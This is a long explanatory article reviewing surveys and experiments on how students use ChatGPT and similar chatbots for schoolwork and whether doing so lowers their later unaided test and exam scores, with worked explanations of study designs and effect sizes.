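# ChatGPT in education: which fears the evidence supports

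## What people feared, and how such fears can be tested

ChatGPT is a chatbot, a program that answers typed requests with newly generated text. The American company OpenAI opened it to the public on November 30, 2022, and students quickly found that it could do homework. Given an essay question, it wrote a fluent essay that matched no existing web page. Given an algebra problem, it produced an answer with the working, though in the first months the answer was often wrong. With a search engine, students still had to read pages that other people had written and turn them into an assignment. Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and other companies soon had their own chatbots, which, like image and sound generators, are a form of generative AI. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) puts ChatGPT's audience at more than 900 million people a week. Almost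 half of the messages come from people of college age, and over a quarter of that group's messages are about learning.

Critics predicted that chatbots would ruin student writing, weaken critical thinking, damage young brains and make cheating universal, while enthusiasts expected them to give every child a patient private tutor. School systems have already acted on the fears. New York City, for example, has banned AI tools in its elementary and middle schools.

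### How many students use chatbots for schoolwork

The widest count of students' chatbot use comes from PISA, a test of 15-year-olds run by the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries. More than 760,000 students in 91 countries and economies took part in 2025. In OECD countries, 46% of students said they used chatbots at least weekly to help them learn. According to the OECD's *Student school life and beyond*, 14% never or almost never used them for any of the schoolwork tasks on the questionnaire, and about one in five used them almost daily. The share of non-users varies widely by country. It is almost 40% in Japan but 4% in Vietnam, according to The Star's *School students who use AI get worse test scores, OECD warns* (2026).

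Children's use of AI rises with age. Common Sense Media (2026), an American nonprofit that studies children and media, surveyed 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 in March 2026. Among those who used AI at all, 74% of children aged 9 to 12 had used it for schoolwork, compared with 91% at ages 13 to 15 and 94% at 16 and 17. Daily schoolwork use rose from 12% to 24% to 30%. Multiplying the first three figures by the share of each age group that uses AI gives roughly 60%, 81% and 86% of all children. These estimates are probably too high, because the survey counted AI summaries at the top of search results as AI use. In Japan, a November 2025 survey of 2,400 students found that 36.6% of elementary, 43.2% of junior high and 73.7% of high school students used conversational AI (The Star, *Over 70 per cent of Japan highschoolers use AI*, 2026). In Taiwan, about 69% of ninth-graders use AI, but only 6.8%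 of them use it daily (Taipei Times, 2025).

*Student Generative Artificial Intelligence Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) found that 94% of British undergraduates used generative AI for assessed work. *Student Generative AI Survey 2025* (Freeman, 2025) found that 88% did, up from 53% the year before.

Estimates of how many American teenagers use AI for schoolwork range from 54% to 84%, and most of the spread probably arises because the surveys asked different groups about different tools. The 84% comes from College Board's *Majority of High School Students Use Generative AI for Schoolwork* (2025), which covers high school students and any generative AI tool. The 54% comes from *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 1,458 teenagers aged 13 to 17 in autumn 2025, which covers only chatbots. It is safer to follow one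 survey series over time. Pew's figure was 13% in 2023 and 26% in 2024, though Pew then asked only about ChatGPT (The Star, *More than half of teens use chatbots for schoolwork, survey finds*, 2026). *More Students Use AI for Homework* (Schwartz and Diliberti, 2026), a RAND Corporation survey of students from middle school to college, found a rise from 48% to 62% between May and December 2025.

"Uses AI for schoolwork" can mean many things, though. In the Pew survey, 10% of teenagers did all or most of their schoolwork with a chatbot's help, 21% did some and 23% a little. The newest detailed figures, from Common Sense Media's *Teens in the AI Era* (2026), put use at 70% of teenagers in April and May 2026. Among those users, 45% had asked for ideas on how to start, 43% had checked a finished answer, and 25% had used an answer unchanged. That last group is about one in six American teenagers,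 but the question did not measure how often they did it.

### The claims, in a form that evidence could contradict

No study could refute the claim that "ChatGPT is making students stupid", because it doesn't specify an outcome or a comparison. But all the common claims can be restated in a form that a study could refute.

1. Students who do their schoolwork with a chatbot later score lower on tests without it than similar students who worked on their own.
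2. Students who write with chatbots write worse essays when they write alone, or hand in essays that grow more and more alike.
3. Students who rely on chatbots become worse at weighing evidence and judging arguments, as measured by a test of those skills.
4. Regular use changes brain activity in a way that lasts after the student closes the chatbot and that goes with poorer thinking.
5. A larger share of students hand in work that is not their own than did so before November 2022.
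6. Students who learn with a chatbot learn much more than they would from ordinary teaching. The hopeful usually have in mind an AI tutor, a chatbot set up to give hints and explanations and to hold back finished answers.

Much of the evidence cited for these claims is opinion. eSchool News (2026) reported that 67% of students in the RAND survey agreed that using AI for schoolwork harms critical thinking, up from 54% earlier in the year. Some teenagers who talked to Pew were blunter ("It destroys young people's minds and brains"). But Heather Schwartz of RAND, who ran the student survey, told Education Week (2026) that believing in the harm does not prove it. Students can't know how they would have turned out if they had done the same homework without the chatbot.

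Inexperience with AI also seems to distort people's guesses about its effects, and not always in the same direction. In the RAND survey, 78% of students who did not use AI thought it harmed critical thinking, against 60% of those who did. When Contractor and Reyes asked students in their experiment how much AI would change their test scores, those who had just worked with it came close to the truth, while those who had worked without it expected too large a gain. So a questionnaire can't establish a claim like the one in Common Sense Media's title, *Teens Who Use AI for Schoolwork Are Handing Off Critical Thinking*. In that survey, 39% of users felt they were missing out on learning and 66% agreed that AI helped them understand their schoolwork, but nobody tested what either group had learned.

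### Why a better essay does not show learning

Teachers grade essays to find out about the student, which works as long as the student has to know things and think about them to write a good essay. Once a chatbot can write one, the mark still measures the quality of the essay but may be a poor measure of the student. Suppose a student who usually earns 65 hands in a chatbot-assisted essay that earns 80. She could have earned that mark because the chatbot explained the subject well and she understood it better, or she could have read nothing and learned less than usual.

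The most important distinction for every claim on the list is therefore between assisted performance, which is how well a student does while the chatbot is available, and unaided performance, which is how well the same student does later without it. Unaided performance is the usual measure of learning. A chatbot can raise the first and lower the second. *Artificial Intelligence in K–12 Schools* (Barnard, Fesler and Loeb) describes an experiment in which high school students who practiced math with an ordinary chatbot did better on the practice problems than students with no AI, but worse on the closed-book exam. A chatbot can also raise both. In the experiment by Contractor and Reyes, students with AI wrote better essays on the day and again a week later without it.

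The usual explanation for a loss is cognitive offloading, which means handing mental work to a tool. Shopping lists offload memory and calculators offload arithmetic, and few people regret no longer memorizing phone numbers. Offloading harms a student's learning only when the work handed over is what the assignment was meant to teach. A history student who has a chatbot fix her commas loses little of what the essay was meant to teach, but she loses most of it if the chatbot picks the argument and the evidence. Homework outsourcing, in which students hand in answers the chatbot produced, is the extreme case. Andreas Schleicher, the OECD's education director, compares it to trying to get fit by watching sports.

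Contractor and Reyes also describe an incentive problem, using a simple economic model. A student normally reads because reading makes her essay better. If the chatbot writes the essay, her reading no longer improves it, so she has less reason to read as well as less reason to write. But a chatbot can also explain a difficult passage on demand, so that she learns more from each minute of reading. Researchers have to measure which effect is larger. They also have to consider total study time, because a student who finishes in half the time may learn just as much per minute and still learn less overall, depending on how she uses the time she saves.

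### What different studies can show

In a randomized experiment, researchers assign students to conditions by chance, so that apart from luck the groups differ only in the condition. If one group then scores higher, the condition is the likely cause. Contractor and Reyes recruited 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in Vermont and randomly assigned them to a computer lab that allowed AI or one that forbade it. All of them had up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic (blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing) and write an essay of about 500 words. Then they took a proctored five-question test without help. About a week later they took a second test and wrote a second essay, again without help. The group without AI averaged 56.3% on the first test and 50.0% on the second. The AI group scored 7.2 percentage points higher on the first and 3.9 points higher on the second.

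The experiment tested a narrower question than whether ChatGPT is good for learning. Only about 70% of the students who could use AI used it, so the experiment measured the effect of access, and the effect of actual use may well be larger. Everyone had the same limited time, so it did not cover students who would use AI to finish early. Students also chose how to use the chatbot instead of being randomly assigned a way to use it. Those who had it write for them showed no lasting benefit on their essays, which fits the fear, but they made up 9% of the AI users, or about seven people.

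No one can randomly give ChatGPT to half the world's schools and keep it from the rest. A difference-in-differences study gets around this by comparing the change over time in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one. Imagine a university where some courses grade take-home essays and others grade proctored exams. Between 2022 and 2024 the average mark in the essay courses rises from 70 to 76, and in the exam courses from 71 to 73. Marks were drifting up anyway, by 2 points, so the method credits ChatGPT with the remaining 4:

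(76 − 70) − (73 − 71) = 4

The answer is right only if average marks in both kinds of course would have risen by the same amount without ChatGPT. If the university also told its essay graders to be more lenient after the pandemic, some of the 4 points are due to that. Researchers therefore check whether the two averages moved together over several earlier years. The method has the advantage of studying real courses over years instead of an hour in a lab. But in this example it uses marks on take-home essays, which again measure assisted performance.

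In a correlational survey, researchers record what people do and how they score, and look for patterns. The leading example is PISA 2025. After adjustment for family background, students who never or almost never used AI to draft writing assignments scored 509 in science, and those who used it this way daily or almost daily scored 481. Schleicher (2026), in *PISA 2025*, equates 20 points with roughly a year of learning, so the 28-point gap amounts to almost a year and a half.

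The OECD warns against reading this pattern as damage done by chatbots. Students who find school hard may ask for help more often, so chatbot use would go along with low scores even if chatbots were harmless. Common Sense Media found that 56% of children who have trouble focusing on assignments use AI for schoolwork at least weekly, against 45% of other children, with similar gaps for children who struggle with math or with essays. Adjusting for family income does not remove the problem, because students can be bad at science without being poor. The pattern also depends on what students use the chatbot for, since weekly users who use it "to help me learn" score about the same as non-users. Country comparisons don't settle the question either. Japan and Estonia do very well with relatively little AI, and Singapore does better still while promoting it.

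### How big is a big effect?

Studies use different tests, so a 5-point difference on one may mean more than a 20-point difference on another. Researchers therefore convert the results to a common unit called the effect size, which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation (SD), the typical spread of scores.

In an invented example, two groups of students sit the same unaided test, marked out of 100. Students who did their homework alone average 70, those who did it with a chatbot average 67, and the standard deviation (SD) is 15. The effect size is (67 − 70) ÷ 15 = −0.20 SD. If scores follow a bell curve, the average chatbot student would rank at about the 42nd percentile of the other group instead of the 50th. If the standard deviation were 30, the same 3-point gap would be −0.10 SD.

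The invented chatbot's harm is twice the size of a typical education program's benefit. In *Interpreting Effect Sizes of Education Interventions*, the education researcher Matthew Kraft (2020) collected 747 randomized trials of programs such as tutoring, new curricula and training courses, and found a median effect of 0.10 SD. He suggests treating effects of 0.20 SD or more as large.

The real results look impressive on the same scale. The 7.2 points in the Middlebury experiment come to 0.28 SD, and the 3.9 points a week later to 0.21 SD. PISA's scale was designed with a standard deviation of 100 points, so the 28-point gap between non-users and daily users is also about 0.28 SD, in the opposite direction. Only the Middlebury figure comes from a comparison that assigned the chatbot at random. But the Middlebury test had just five questions, so 7.2 points is about a third of one extra correct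 answer, and students took it minutes after studying exactly that topic. Kraft found that effects tend to be larger on narrow tests close to what students have just studied than on broad ones, and 0.28 SD on a short quiz about carbon capture is much easier to achieve than 0.10 SD on an end-of-year exam.

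## What happens when a chatbot gives students the answers

The first of the six claims is that students who do their schoolwork with a chatbot later score lower without it. This claim rests on an idea about practice that is much older than chatbots, and researchers have tested it in dozens of experiments.

### Why practice has to take effort

Suppose a student has ten equations to solve at home. For each one, she has to identify the type of equation, remember the method, carry out the steps and check that the result makes sense. Recalling the method makes it easier to recall next time, and her mistakes show her which steps she hasn't understood. If she copies the solutions from a chatbot, she hands in a better sheet, but she has recalled nothing and made no mistakes to learn from. She may read the solutions and find every step reasonable, but in the exam she will have to produce the steps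 herself, which is a different skill.

Psychologists have long known that practice that goes smoothly often teaches little. Nick Soderstrom and Robert Bjork use the term "desirable difficulties" for changes that slow students down during practice but improve what they remember and can apply later. Examples include spreading practice out over time, mixing different types of task, and testing oneself instead of rereading (Cardoso-Silva, *The Wrong Test*, 2026). A chatbot that supplies answers removes the difficulty and, if the theory is right, the benefit too. Even Microsoft, which sells chatbots to schools, warns in its research review, *Learning outcomes with GenAI in the classroom* (2025), that students who depend too much on chatbots form weaker memories.

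A difficulty is only desirable if the student can overcome it, though. A student who spends an hour stuck because she has forgotten what a denominator is learns very little, and a chatbot could remind her in seconds. So the theory also leaves room for a chatbot to help by removing obstacles unrelated to what the exercise is meant to teach.

### The experiment in Turkey

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in *PNAS* in 2025) provides the best-known evidence for harm. It reports a randomized experiment with nearly 1,000 students at a large high school in Turkey. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, about fifty classes in grades 9 to 11 took part in four 90-minute math sessions in autumn 2023. In each session, students reviewed a topic they had already covered in class, worked through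 practice problems, and then took an exam without notes or computers.

The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to one of three kinds of practice. Some classes had only their textbook and notes. Others had GPT Base, a chat window much like ChatGPT that ran on GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. The rest had GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model but had instructions to give hints and hold back the answer. The researchers had given GPT Tutor the correct solutions in advance, and teachers had contributed to its hints.

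During practice, the GPT Base students scored 48% higher than the textbook group and the GPT Tutor students 127% higher. On the exam, the GPT Base students scored 17% lower than the textbook group, while the GPT Tutor students scored about the same.

The 17% loss is a share of the textbook group's average score, not 17 points. Contractor and Reyes convert it to 0.19 SD, or about 5 points on this 100-point exam (SD 27.7). If 5 points is 17% of the textbook group's average, that average was only about 31, so the exam was hard for everyone. A loss of 0.19 SD is still nearly twice the gain from a typical education program in Kraft's collection.

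In surveys accompanying the experiment, students who had used GPT Base didn't realize they had learned less, and those who had used GPT Tutor thought they had done better on the exam than they had. The practice scores would have misled a teacher too, because GPT Tutor more than doubled them but its users knew no more at the end than the students with the textbook.

Bastani and colleagues concluded that students had used GPT Base as a "crutch". The researchers read what students had typed and found that many simply asked for the answer, The Hechinger Report wrote. But the same article points to another possible reason some of these students did badly, which is that they had studied wrong methods. GPT Base solved only about half of the problems correctly, getting the arithmetic wrong 8% of the time and the method wrong 42% of the time. GPT Tutor made few such errors because it had the solutions.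 The two chatbots therefore differed both in how readily they gave answers and in how often the answers were right.

If the chatbot's wrong methods caused the loss, the Turkish result is out of date, because chatbots now solve nearly all high school math problems correctly. If copying caused it, the problem may have grown, because more reliable answers give students more reason to copy than they had in 2023.

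### The same loss with correct answers

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomized experiments with 1,222 American adults, recruited online and paid a few dollars for about 15 minutes. The researchers gave their chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5, each problem together with its solution, so that a participant could type "answer?" and get a correct reply at once.

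In the first experiment, one group worked on 12 fraction problems with the chatbot and another worked on them alone. The first group then lost the chatbot without warning, and everyone got three more problems. The second experiment repeated this with some fixes, and the third used reading questions from practice materials for the SAT, the American college entrance exam. Participants could skip any problem. The figures below are for the last three problems, when nobody had a chatbot, and exclude participants who failed simple checks.

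| Experiment | Solved, chatbot group | Solved, control group | Skipped, chatbot group | Skipped, control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions (305 people) | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, repaired design (585 people) | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading (168 people) | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The chatbot group solved fewer problems each time. The effect sizes were −0.45, −0.20 and −0.42 SD, and all three differences were statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce differences this large. The second result is the most trustworthy because that experiment fixed a flaw in the first. The first experiment excluded people who had solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, which removed 26% of the control group but only 3% of the chatbot group, because weak participants could pass with the chatbot's answers. The chatbot group therefore kept more weak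 participants, which exaggerated the gap. The second experiment instead excluded people based on a short test taken before the chatbot was available, and the gap shrank from 17 points to 6.

Liu and colleagues stress the skipping, which they interpret as a loss of persistence. Skipped problems count as unsolved in the table, and they account for about half the damage in each experiment (9 of 17 points in the first, 3 of 6 in the second, and 7 of 13 in the third). In the second experiment, though, the difference in skipping was small enough to be chance. These adults had all learned fractions years ago, so ten minutes with a chatbot probably didn't make them forget. More likely, some of them had got used to instant answers and no longer felt like working. Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, so that ordinary effort starts to feel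 excessive, but they did not test this explanation.

It is unclear how well this carries over to schools. The participants earned the same money whether they answered or skipped, and the researchers had told them that wrong answers carried no penalty. Students doing homework alone may be closer to these participants than students in a final exam, who have a reason to keep going.

### Learning something new

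These adults had learned fractions before, but *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) studied people learning something new. Its 52 participants were programmers who used the programming language Python every week, and more than half had been coding for at least seven years. None knew Trio, a Python package for running several tasks at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two small tasks with Trio, and a random half were given a chatbot that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

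The chatbot group scored about 4 points lower on a 27-point quiz, which Shen and Tamkin report as a 17% difference (0.74 SD). It scored lower despite having covered more of the quiz material, since four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second task. The chatbot group did not save a significant amount of time, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the chatbot. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding errors in code. The programmers who worked alone had run into more errors and had to fix them, which probably taught them. They also felt that they had learned more, so people's impressions matched the quiz results, unlike in Turkey.

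Both authors did the work at Anthropic, which sells chatbots to programmers, so the result goes against the company's commercial interest. But each group had only 26 people, and the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.3 SD. In an earlier pilot with 20 people, the loss was 1.7 SD. As in the fraction experiments, the effect shrank when the researchers used more people and a better design.

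The pilots also showed that people recruited online may use AI even when told not to. On one platform, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it, and about 25% still did after a stricter warning. Shen and Tamkin moved to a platform where they could record screens. Liu and colleagues asked their participants not to use outside help. Any who secretly did could have distorted the results in either direction, depending on whether they cheated during the practice or the test.

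### Where the loss is small or missing

When reading, a student can ask a chatbot about a text without having it do an exercise for her. *Designing and Evaluating AI Margin Notes in Document Reader Software* (2025) summarizes an experiment by Kreijkes and colleagues in which high school students studied texts by taking notes, taking notes with a chatbot available, or only asking the chatbot questions. Three days later, students who had taken notes, with or without the chatbot, did better on a reading comprehension test than those who had only used the chatbot. Among students who had the chatbot, requiring notes raised scores by a modest 0.13 to 0.14 standard deviations. No group read the texts without notes or a chatbot, so the experiment can't show whether using the chatbot was worse than just reading.

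The clearest null result comes from *Does AI Help or Hurt Learning?* (Franco, Irmert and Isaksson, 2026), an experiment in which 572 students at the University of Nottingham in Britain were taught Esperanto, an invented language that hardly anyone speaks. They studied a lesson for 15 minutes and then did practice questions for about 20. One group could browse the web, one could use ChatGPT, and one could use ChatGPT and got written advice on how to learn with it. Everyone then took a 15-question exam without help. Compared with the web group, the students with ChatGPT scored 0.04 standard deviations higher and those with ChatGPT and advice scored 0.12 lower. Neither difference was statistically significant.

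With about 190 students per group, the margin of error is roughly 0.2 SD either way, so a loss as large as the one in Turkey is unlikely here, but a smaller one could have gone undetected. *The Effects of Generative AI on Learning* (2024), the plan the researchers registered beforehand, blocked AI websites for the control group but left the rest of the web open, and it listed Google Translate use as something to measure. A student practicing Esperanto with Google Translate open can also get ready answers. The experiment therefore compared ChatGPT with the ordinary internet, which is a fair comparison for 2022, and not with a textbook.

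The students with ChatGPT attempted fewer practice questions but, on average, did no worse on the exam. Either those questions taught little, or the chatbot's explanations made up for the practice they missed.

Other experiments also had mixed results. Contractor and Reyes collected 14 randomized experiments in which students worked with or without AI and then took a test without it. On average, students who had used AI scored 0.19 SD higher on the test, with a likely range of 0.08 to 0.29. The loss for GPT Base in Turkey was the largest among the 14. Many of these experiments used a purpose-built tutor or gave students a week or more of guided study, so they do not show what happens when a chatbot simply gives students the answers. Two of them come closer to testing that. Programming students in Munich who could use ChatGPT freely for a 90-minute exercise did better on the exercise but learned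 about as much as students without it. In a ten-session course for beginners aged 10 to 17, students with an AI code generator did 1.67 SD better during training but about as well as the others on the test right afterwards.

Chatbots reliably raise assisted performance but only sometimes lower unaided performance. The type of task may partly explain the difference. A clear explanation can teach someone what carbon capture is, and Contractor and Reyes found gains on topics like that. Solving equations or finding bugs takes practice, and losses were larger in experiments on those skills. *Does the Use of Generative AI Undermine Learning* reports two randomized experiments that tested students two weeks after they had worked with AI. Students who had used it to write essays showed no loss. Those who had used it to produce references, a task with strict rules, scored 1.3 SD lower than students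 who had worked without it. Effects that large are rare in education research, so this one probably overstates the harm, but the contrast between the tasks is plausible.

### Asking for hints and asking for answers

Many teachers conclude from this that students should ask the chatbot for hints and explanations, but not for answers. The evidence for this rule is weaker than it looks, because most of it comes from comparing people who chose how to use the chatbot.

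In the second experiment of Liu and colleagues, 61% of the people with a chatbot said they had mainly used it to get answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. The 27% who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the control group's 77%. The hints may not explain why they did better than the people who got answers, because they may have been more able or more motivated to begin with. The remaining 12% didn't use the chatbot, and they solved 89%. An unused chatbot can hardly have made them 12 points better than the control group, so they must have been more able or more motivated from the start. The researchers had tested everyone beforehand and found no significant difference between these groups, but the test's three easy fraction problems were not enough to reveal one.

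Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings of the programmers in their chatbot group and sorted them into six patterns of use. The three patterns with high average quiz scores (65% to 86%) were asking only conceptual questions, asking for code together with an explanation, and getting the code first and then asking questions until it made sense. The three with low averages (24% to 39%) were leaving all the code to the chatbot, leaving more and more of it to the chatbot as the session went on, and repeatedly asking it to fix errors. Programmers in the last pattern were also the slowest, at 31 minutes on average. Each pattern had between two and seven people, and the 86% average comes from the group of two. The programmers chose how to use the chatbot, so the differences in scores may reflect how curious they already were.

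Franco and colleagues found that Esperanto students who pasted practice questions into ChatGPT got through more questions but did worse on the exam. Strömberg and colleagues also found that in Chinese secondary schools, AI lowered exam scores mainly among the students who finished their homework fastest.

To find out whether the way of asking causes the difference, researchers have to steer students by chance. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments that did so, and in four of them the students whom the researchers had steered away from ready answers scored higher without AI:

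- GPT Tutor beat GPT Base by 0.18 SD in Turkey, though its better accuracy may explain part of this.
- The note-taking requirement in the experiment by Kreijkes and colleagues was worth 0.13 to 0.14 SD.
- Written guidance on how to use a course chatbot added 0.22 SD in *Guidance Over Adoption* (2026), an experiment in Chile.
- A structured sequence of prompts added 0.78 SD in an engineering class, but only 95 students took part, counting those who had no AI at all.

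In Munich, a tutor that guided students without solving the exercise did no better than plain ChatGPT. In the Esperanto experiment, students who got written advice pasted fewer questions into ChatGPT than those who did not, as the researchers had hoped, but they scored no higher. If pasting had caused the poor exam results, less pasting should have improved them. Pasting probably hurts some students, and in others it is a sign that they were already struggling.

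It is also hard to steer students away from asking for answers, because copying them is convenient. In the laboratory experiments in *Training to Code with Generative AI* (Lehmann, Cornelius and Sting, 2024), students learned to program with ChatGPT. Those who could copy and paste asked for solutions about three times as often as those who could not, but they did not ask for more explanations. Making students work alone first is not a sure remedy either. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025), some economics students had a chatbot tutor from the start and others only after ten minutes of independent reading. The students with immediate access gained 0.34 SD more than those with only the textbook, and the students with delayed access gained a statistically insignificant 0.13 SD more.

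### What short experiments miss

Nearly all of this evidence comes from sessions of ten to ninety minutes, followed immediately by a test on the same topic. The benefits of practice that feels hard often appear only later, so an immediate test may underestimate what students lose when a chatbot makes practice easy. It may also overestimate the loss if the main effect is a brief drop in effort that is gone by the next morning. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether the effect they found lasts even a few hours. Kreijkes and colleagues waited three days before testing students, and Contractor and Reyes waited a week, but both delays are short compared with a school year.

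The experiments also don't give students time to catch up. In Turkey the exam immediately followed the practice. Normally a student who has copied her homework for three weeks can still study the weekend before the test, and she may learn most of the material then. But school subjects build on themselves. A 5-point loss on one topic is unimportant, but a student who never gets comfortable with fractions will struggle with algebra the following year, and an experiment on a single topic can't measure that. Liu and colleagues warn that small losses could add up unnoticed over years. Neither they nor those who expect students to adapt have data on this.

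Experiments that last a whole semester are rare and usually small. UMass Amherst's *One Class Used AI, One Didn’t. Their Exam Scores Were the Same* describes one in which the economist Christian Rojas taught the same course to two groups. He encouraged 29 students to use AI, with rules and guidance, and barred the other 28 from using it. The exam scores did not differ. But with so few students, only a difference of about half a standard deviation or more could have been distinguished from chance, which is more than twice the loss in Turkey. Most students who use a chatbot for homework also don't get the guidance Rojas gave his.

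## Homework and exam scores since ChatGPT was released

In experiments, students use a chatbot the researchers provide. Researchers need school records to study what happens over years when teenagers choose their own chatbots and do their homework unobserved. Two large studies using such records appeared in 2026, one from China and one from the United States.

### Exam scores in a Chinese county

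*The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) followed 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12 for up to 30 months between September 2022 and June 2025. The students attended nine schools in one county in central China and made up 90% of the county's secondary students. They took closed-book exams in every subject every month. They also fetched and submitted their weekend homework on a digital platform that logged both times, so the study had homework scores, a rough measure of homework time and exam scores for the same students.

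In a June 2025 questionnaire, the county's education bureau asked students when they had first used generative AI. Almost none had used it in autumn 2022, and about 80% had by June 2025, mostly Chinese chatbots such as Doubao and DeepSeek. Adoption was slow through 2023 and sped up in September 2024 and January 2025, when DeepSeek released better models.

Because students started in different months, the researchers could use a form of difference-in-differences for staggered adoption. Take the students who started in October 2023. The method compares their average score in September 2023, the last month before they started, with their average in March 2024, and subtracts the change over the same months among students who never used AI. If the starters went from 101 to 82 and the never-users from 100 to 101 (invented figures), the estimated effect is

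(82 − 101) − (101 − 100) = −20

The researchers repeat this for every starting month and average the results for students who had used AI for the same length of time. An unusually hard exam in March isn't mistaken for an effect of AI, because students who never used AI took it too.

Six to ten months after students started using AI, their homework scores were 18% higher than they would otherwise have been, and their time per assignment had fallen from 64 to 45 minutes. Their monthly exam scores were 20% lower. The drop in exam scores was small in the first month and grew for about half a year, whereas the students in Turkey did worse on the same day. Strömberg and colleagues think the Chinese students needed time to learn how to get their homework done with general-purpose chatbots.

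China's high school and university entrance exams matter much more to students than the monthly tests, because they decide where students study next. Students who had used AI for two years or more scored 24% lower on the high school exam and 18% lower on the university exam. Averaged over all users, the loss was about 7% on each exam. Both exams cover several years of material, so a student who started using AI in January 2025 had learned most of it beforehand.

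Riley (2026), in *The Penalty Students Pay for Using AI*, writes that overall performance on the high school exam had fallen by 24% by June 2025, but that figure applies only to the students who had used AI longest. There can't have been many of them, since few students used AI before 2024. The entrance-exam results are also weaker evidence than the monthly ones, because students take each entrance exam only once, so the researchers had to use an ordinary monthly exam as the "before" score.

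### Could something else have caused the drop?

Students reported their starting dates from memory. Teachers told them to check when they had registered in their apps, but nobody knows how many did. Scores did not start falling before the reported dates, as they would have if those dates were too late. Dates that were too early, perhaps because students registered long before they used the app much, would make the loss seem to build up more slowly than it did. That may explain part of the six-month build-up, but it would not change the size of the full loss. Henkel (2026), in *Does AI help with homework but harm exam performance?*, adds that the paper gives little information about exam quality.

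Researchers usually check a difference-in-differences study by seeing whether the two groups moved together beforehand. Users and never-users did, and their averages differed by only about 0.2%. This is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out that something else happened to students in the month they started using AI. Gabriel Demombynes gives an example in the World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital*. Many Chinese parents move away for work, and their children's grades often drop. If some of those children also started using a chatbot around then, the estimated effect of the chatbot would include the effect of their parents' absence.

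Strömberg and colleagues respond that most students did not use AI in 2022 and 2023, and family crises must have happened to them too. Yet only five students in the data set who didn't use AI lost more than 20% over six months. So such events can't explain most of the drop, although Demombynes thinks the true effect could be somewhat smaller than the paper's estimate.

Teachers wrote and graded the monthly exams, and they may have changed them as more of their students used AI. To check this, the researchers looked at exams in grades 9 and 12 that were identical across the county, and found a loss of about 23%. They also found no sign that students who never used AI did worse in classes where many others used it.

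Some of the data look odd. The questionnaire reached students through their teachers, and teenagers might be expected to hide AI use from teachers. Students who falsely said they never used AI should have very short homework times. But even the fastest never-users took about 50 minutes per assignment, while more than half of the users took less. Either nearly everyone told the truth or the data have some feature that the paper doesn't explain. Secret users would have made the estimated loss too small, so this is no reason to think the loss is exaggerated. The family records also look odd, because they put about three-quarters of families below 1,000 yuan (roughly $140) a month in a county where economic output per person is almost $6,000 a year. The researchers use these records to show that users and never-users came from similar homes, so errors in the records would weaken that check.

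The study covers one county in China, where students spend about 35 hours a week in class and prepare for high-stakes exams. Stopping practice may hurt these students more than American students whose schools test less and assign less homework, or it may hurt them less because they still spend so many hours in class. Finding out would require similar studies elsewhere.

### Is the loss believably large?

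The 20% drop in monthly exam scores equals 1.4 standard deviations (SD), compared with Kraft's threshold of 0.20 SD for a large effect. If scores follow a bell curve, the average user would fall to about the 8th percentile of never-users. Demombynes calls the Chinese figure extraordinarily large and compares it with an AI tutoring program in Nigeria that raised scores by 0.31 SD.

Strömberg and colleagues explain that much of this comes from averaging each student's scores across seven to nine subjects. A student who is good at history and bad at physics ends up near the middle, so the averages are less spread out than the scores in any one subject, and the same drop counts as more standard deviations. In math alone, the loss was 22%, or 0.84 SD, which is still more than four times Kraft's threshold. A loss of that size would put the average user at about the 20th percentile.

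The Chinese study also notes that its percentage losses resemble the 17% loss in Turkey. This comparison is misleading because the Turkish exam was so hard that a drop of a few points was a 17% loss. Measured in standard deviations, the Turkish loss was less than a quarter of the Chinese loss in math.

The lost homework time seems too small to explain the drop in exam scores. Students saved between 2.2 and 2.8 hours a week, or 5% to 6% of their total study time, but their exam scores fell by 20%. The researchers suggest that students who outsource their weekend homework probably outsource weekday tasks too. They also argue that practice makes later lessons easier to absorb, so a student who skips it gets less out of class. Both explanations are plausible, but the study didn't measure weekday work or attention in class.

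The loss also shrank over time. Five months after they started using AI, students who started in late 2022 had lost about 25%, and those who started in early 2025 had lost about 16%. A change in who used AI can't explain this, because the loss also shrank among students who started in October 2022. Teachers and students may have adapted. For a student starting now, 16% is a better estimate than 25%, if the Chinese result applies to her at all.

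The total harm to exam scores still grew, because far more students were using AI. Strömberg and colleagues estimate that AI lowered the county's average exam score by 3.4% over the two school years to June 2024, and that the loss had reached 9.9% by June 2025. They think few people noticed at first because each teacher sees only one subject. About 4% of students have a drop this large in a single subject even without AI, so it doesn't look alarming.

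### Who lost the most

All the figures in the table are changes in monthly exam scores six to ten months after students started using AI.

| Subject or group | Change in exam scores |
|---|---|
| Social sciences | −27% |
| Science and math | −22% |
| English | −17% |
| Chinese | −9% |
| Grades 7 to 9 | −24% |
| Grades 10 to 12 | −17% |
| Boys | −22% |
| Girls | −18% |
| Highest-scoring third before AI | −24% |
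| Lowest-scoring third before AI | −16% |
| Up to 1 hour of AI a week | −5% |
| 5 hours of AI or more a week | −30% |

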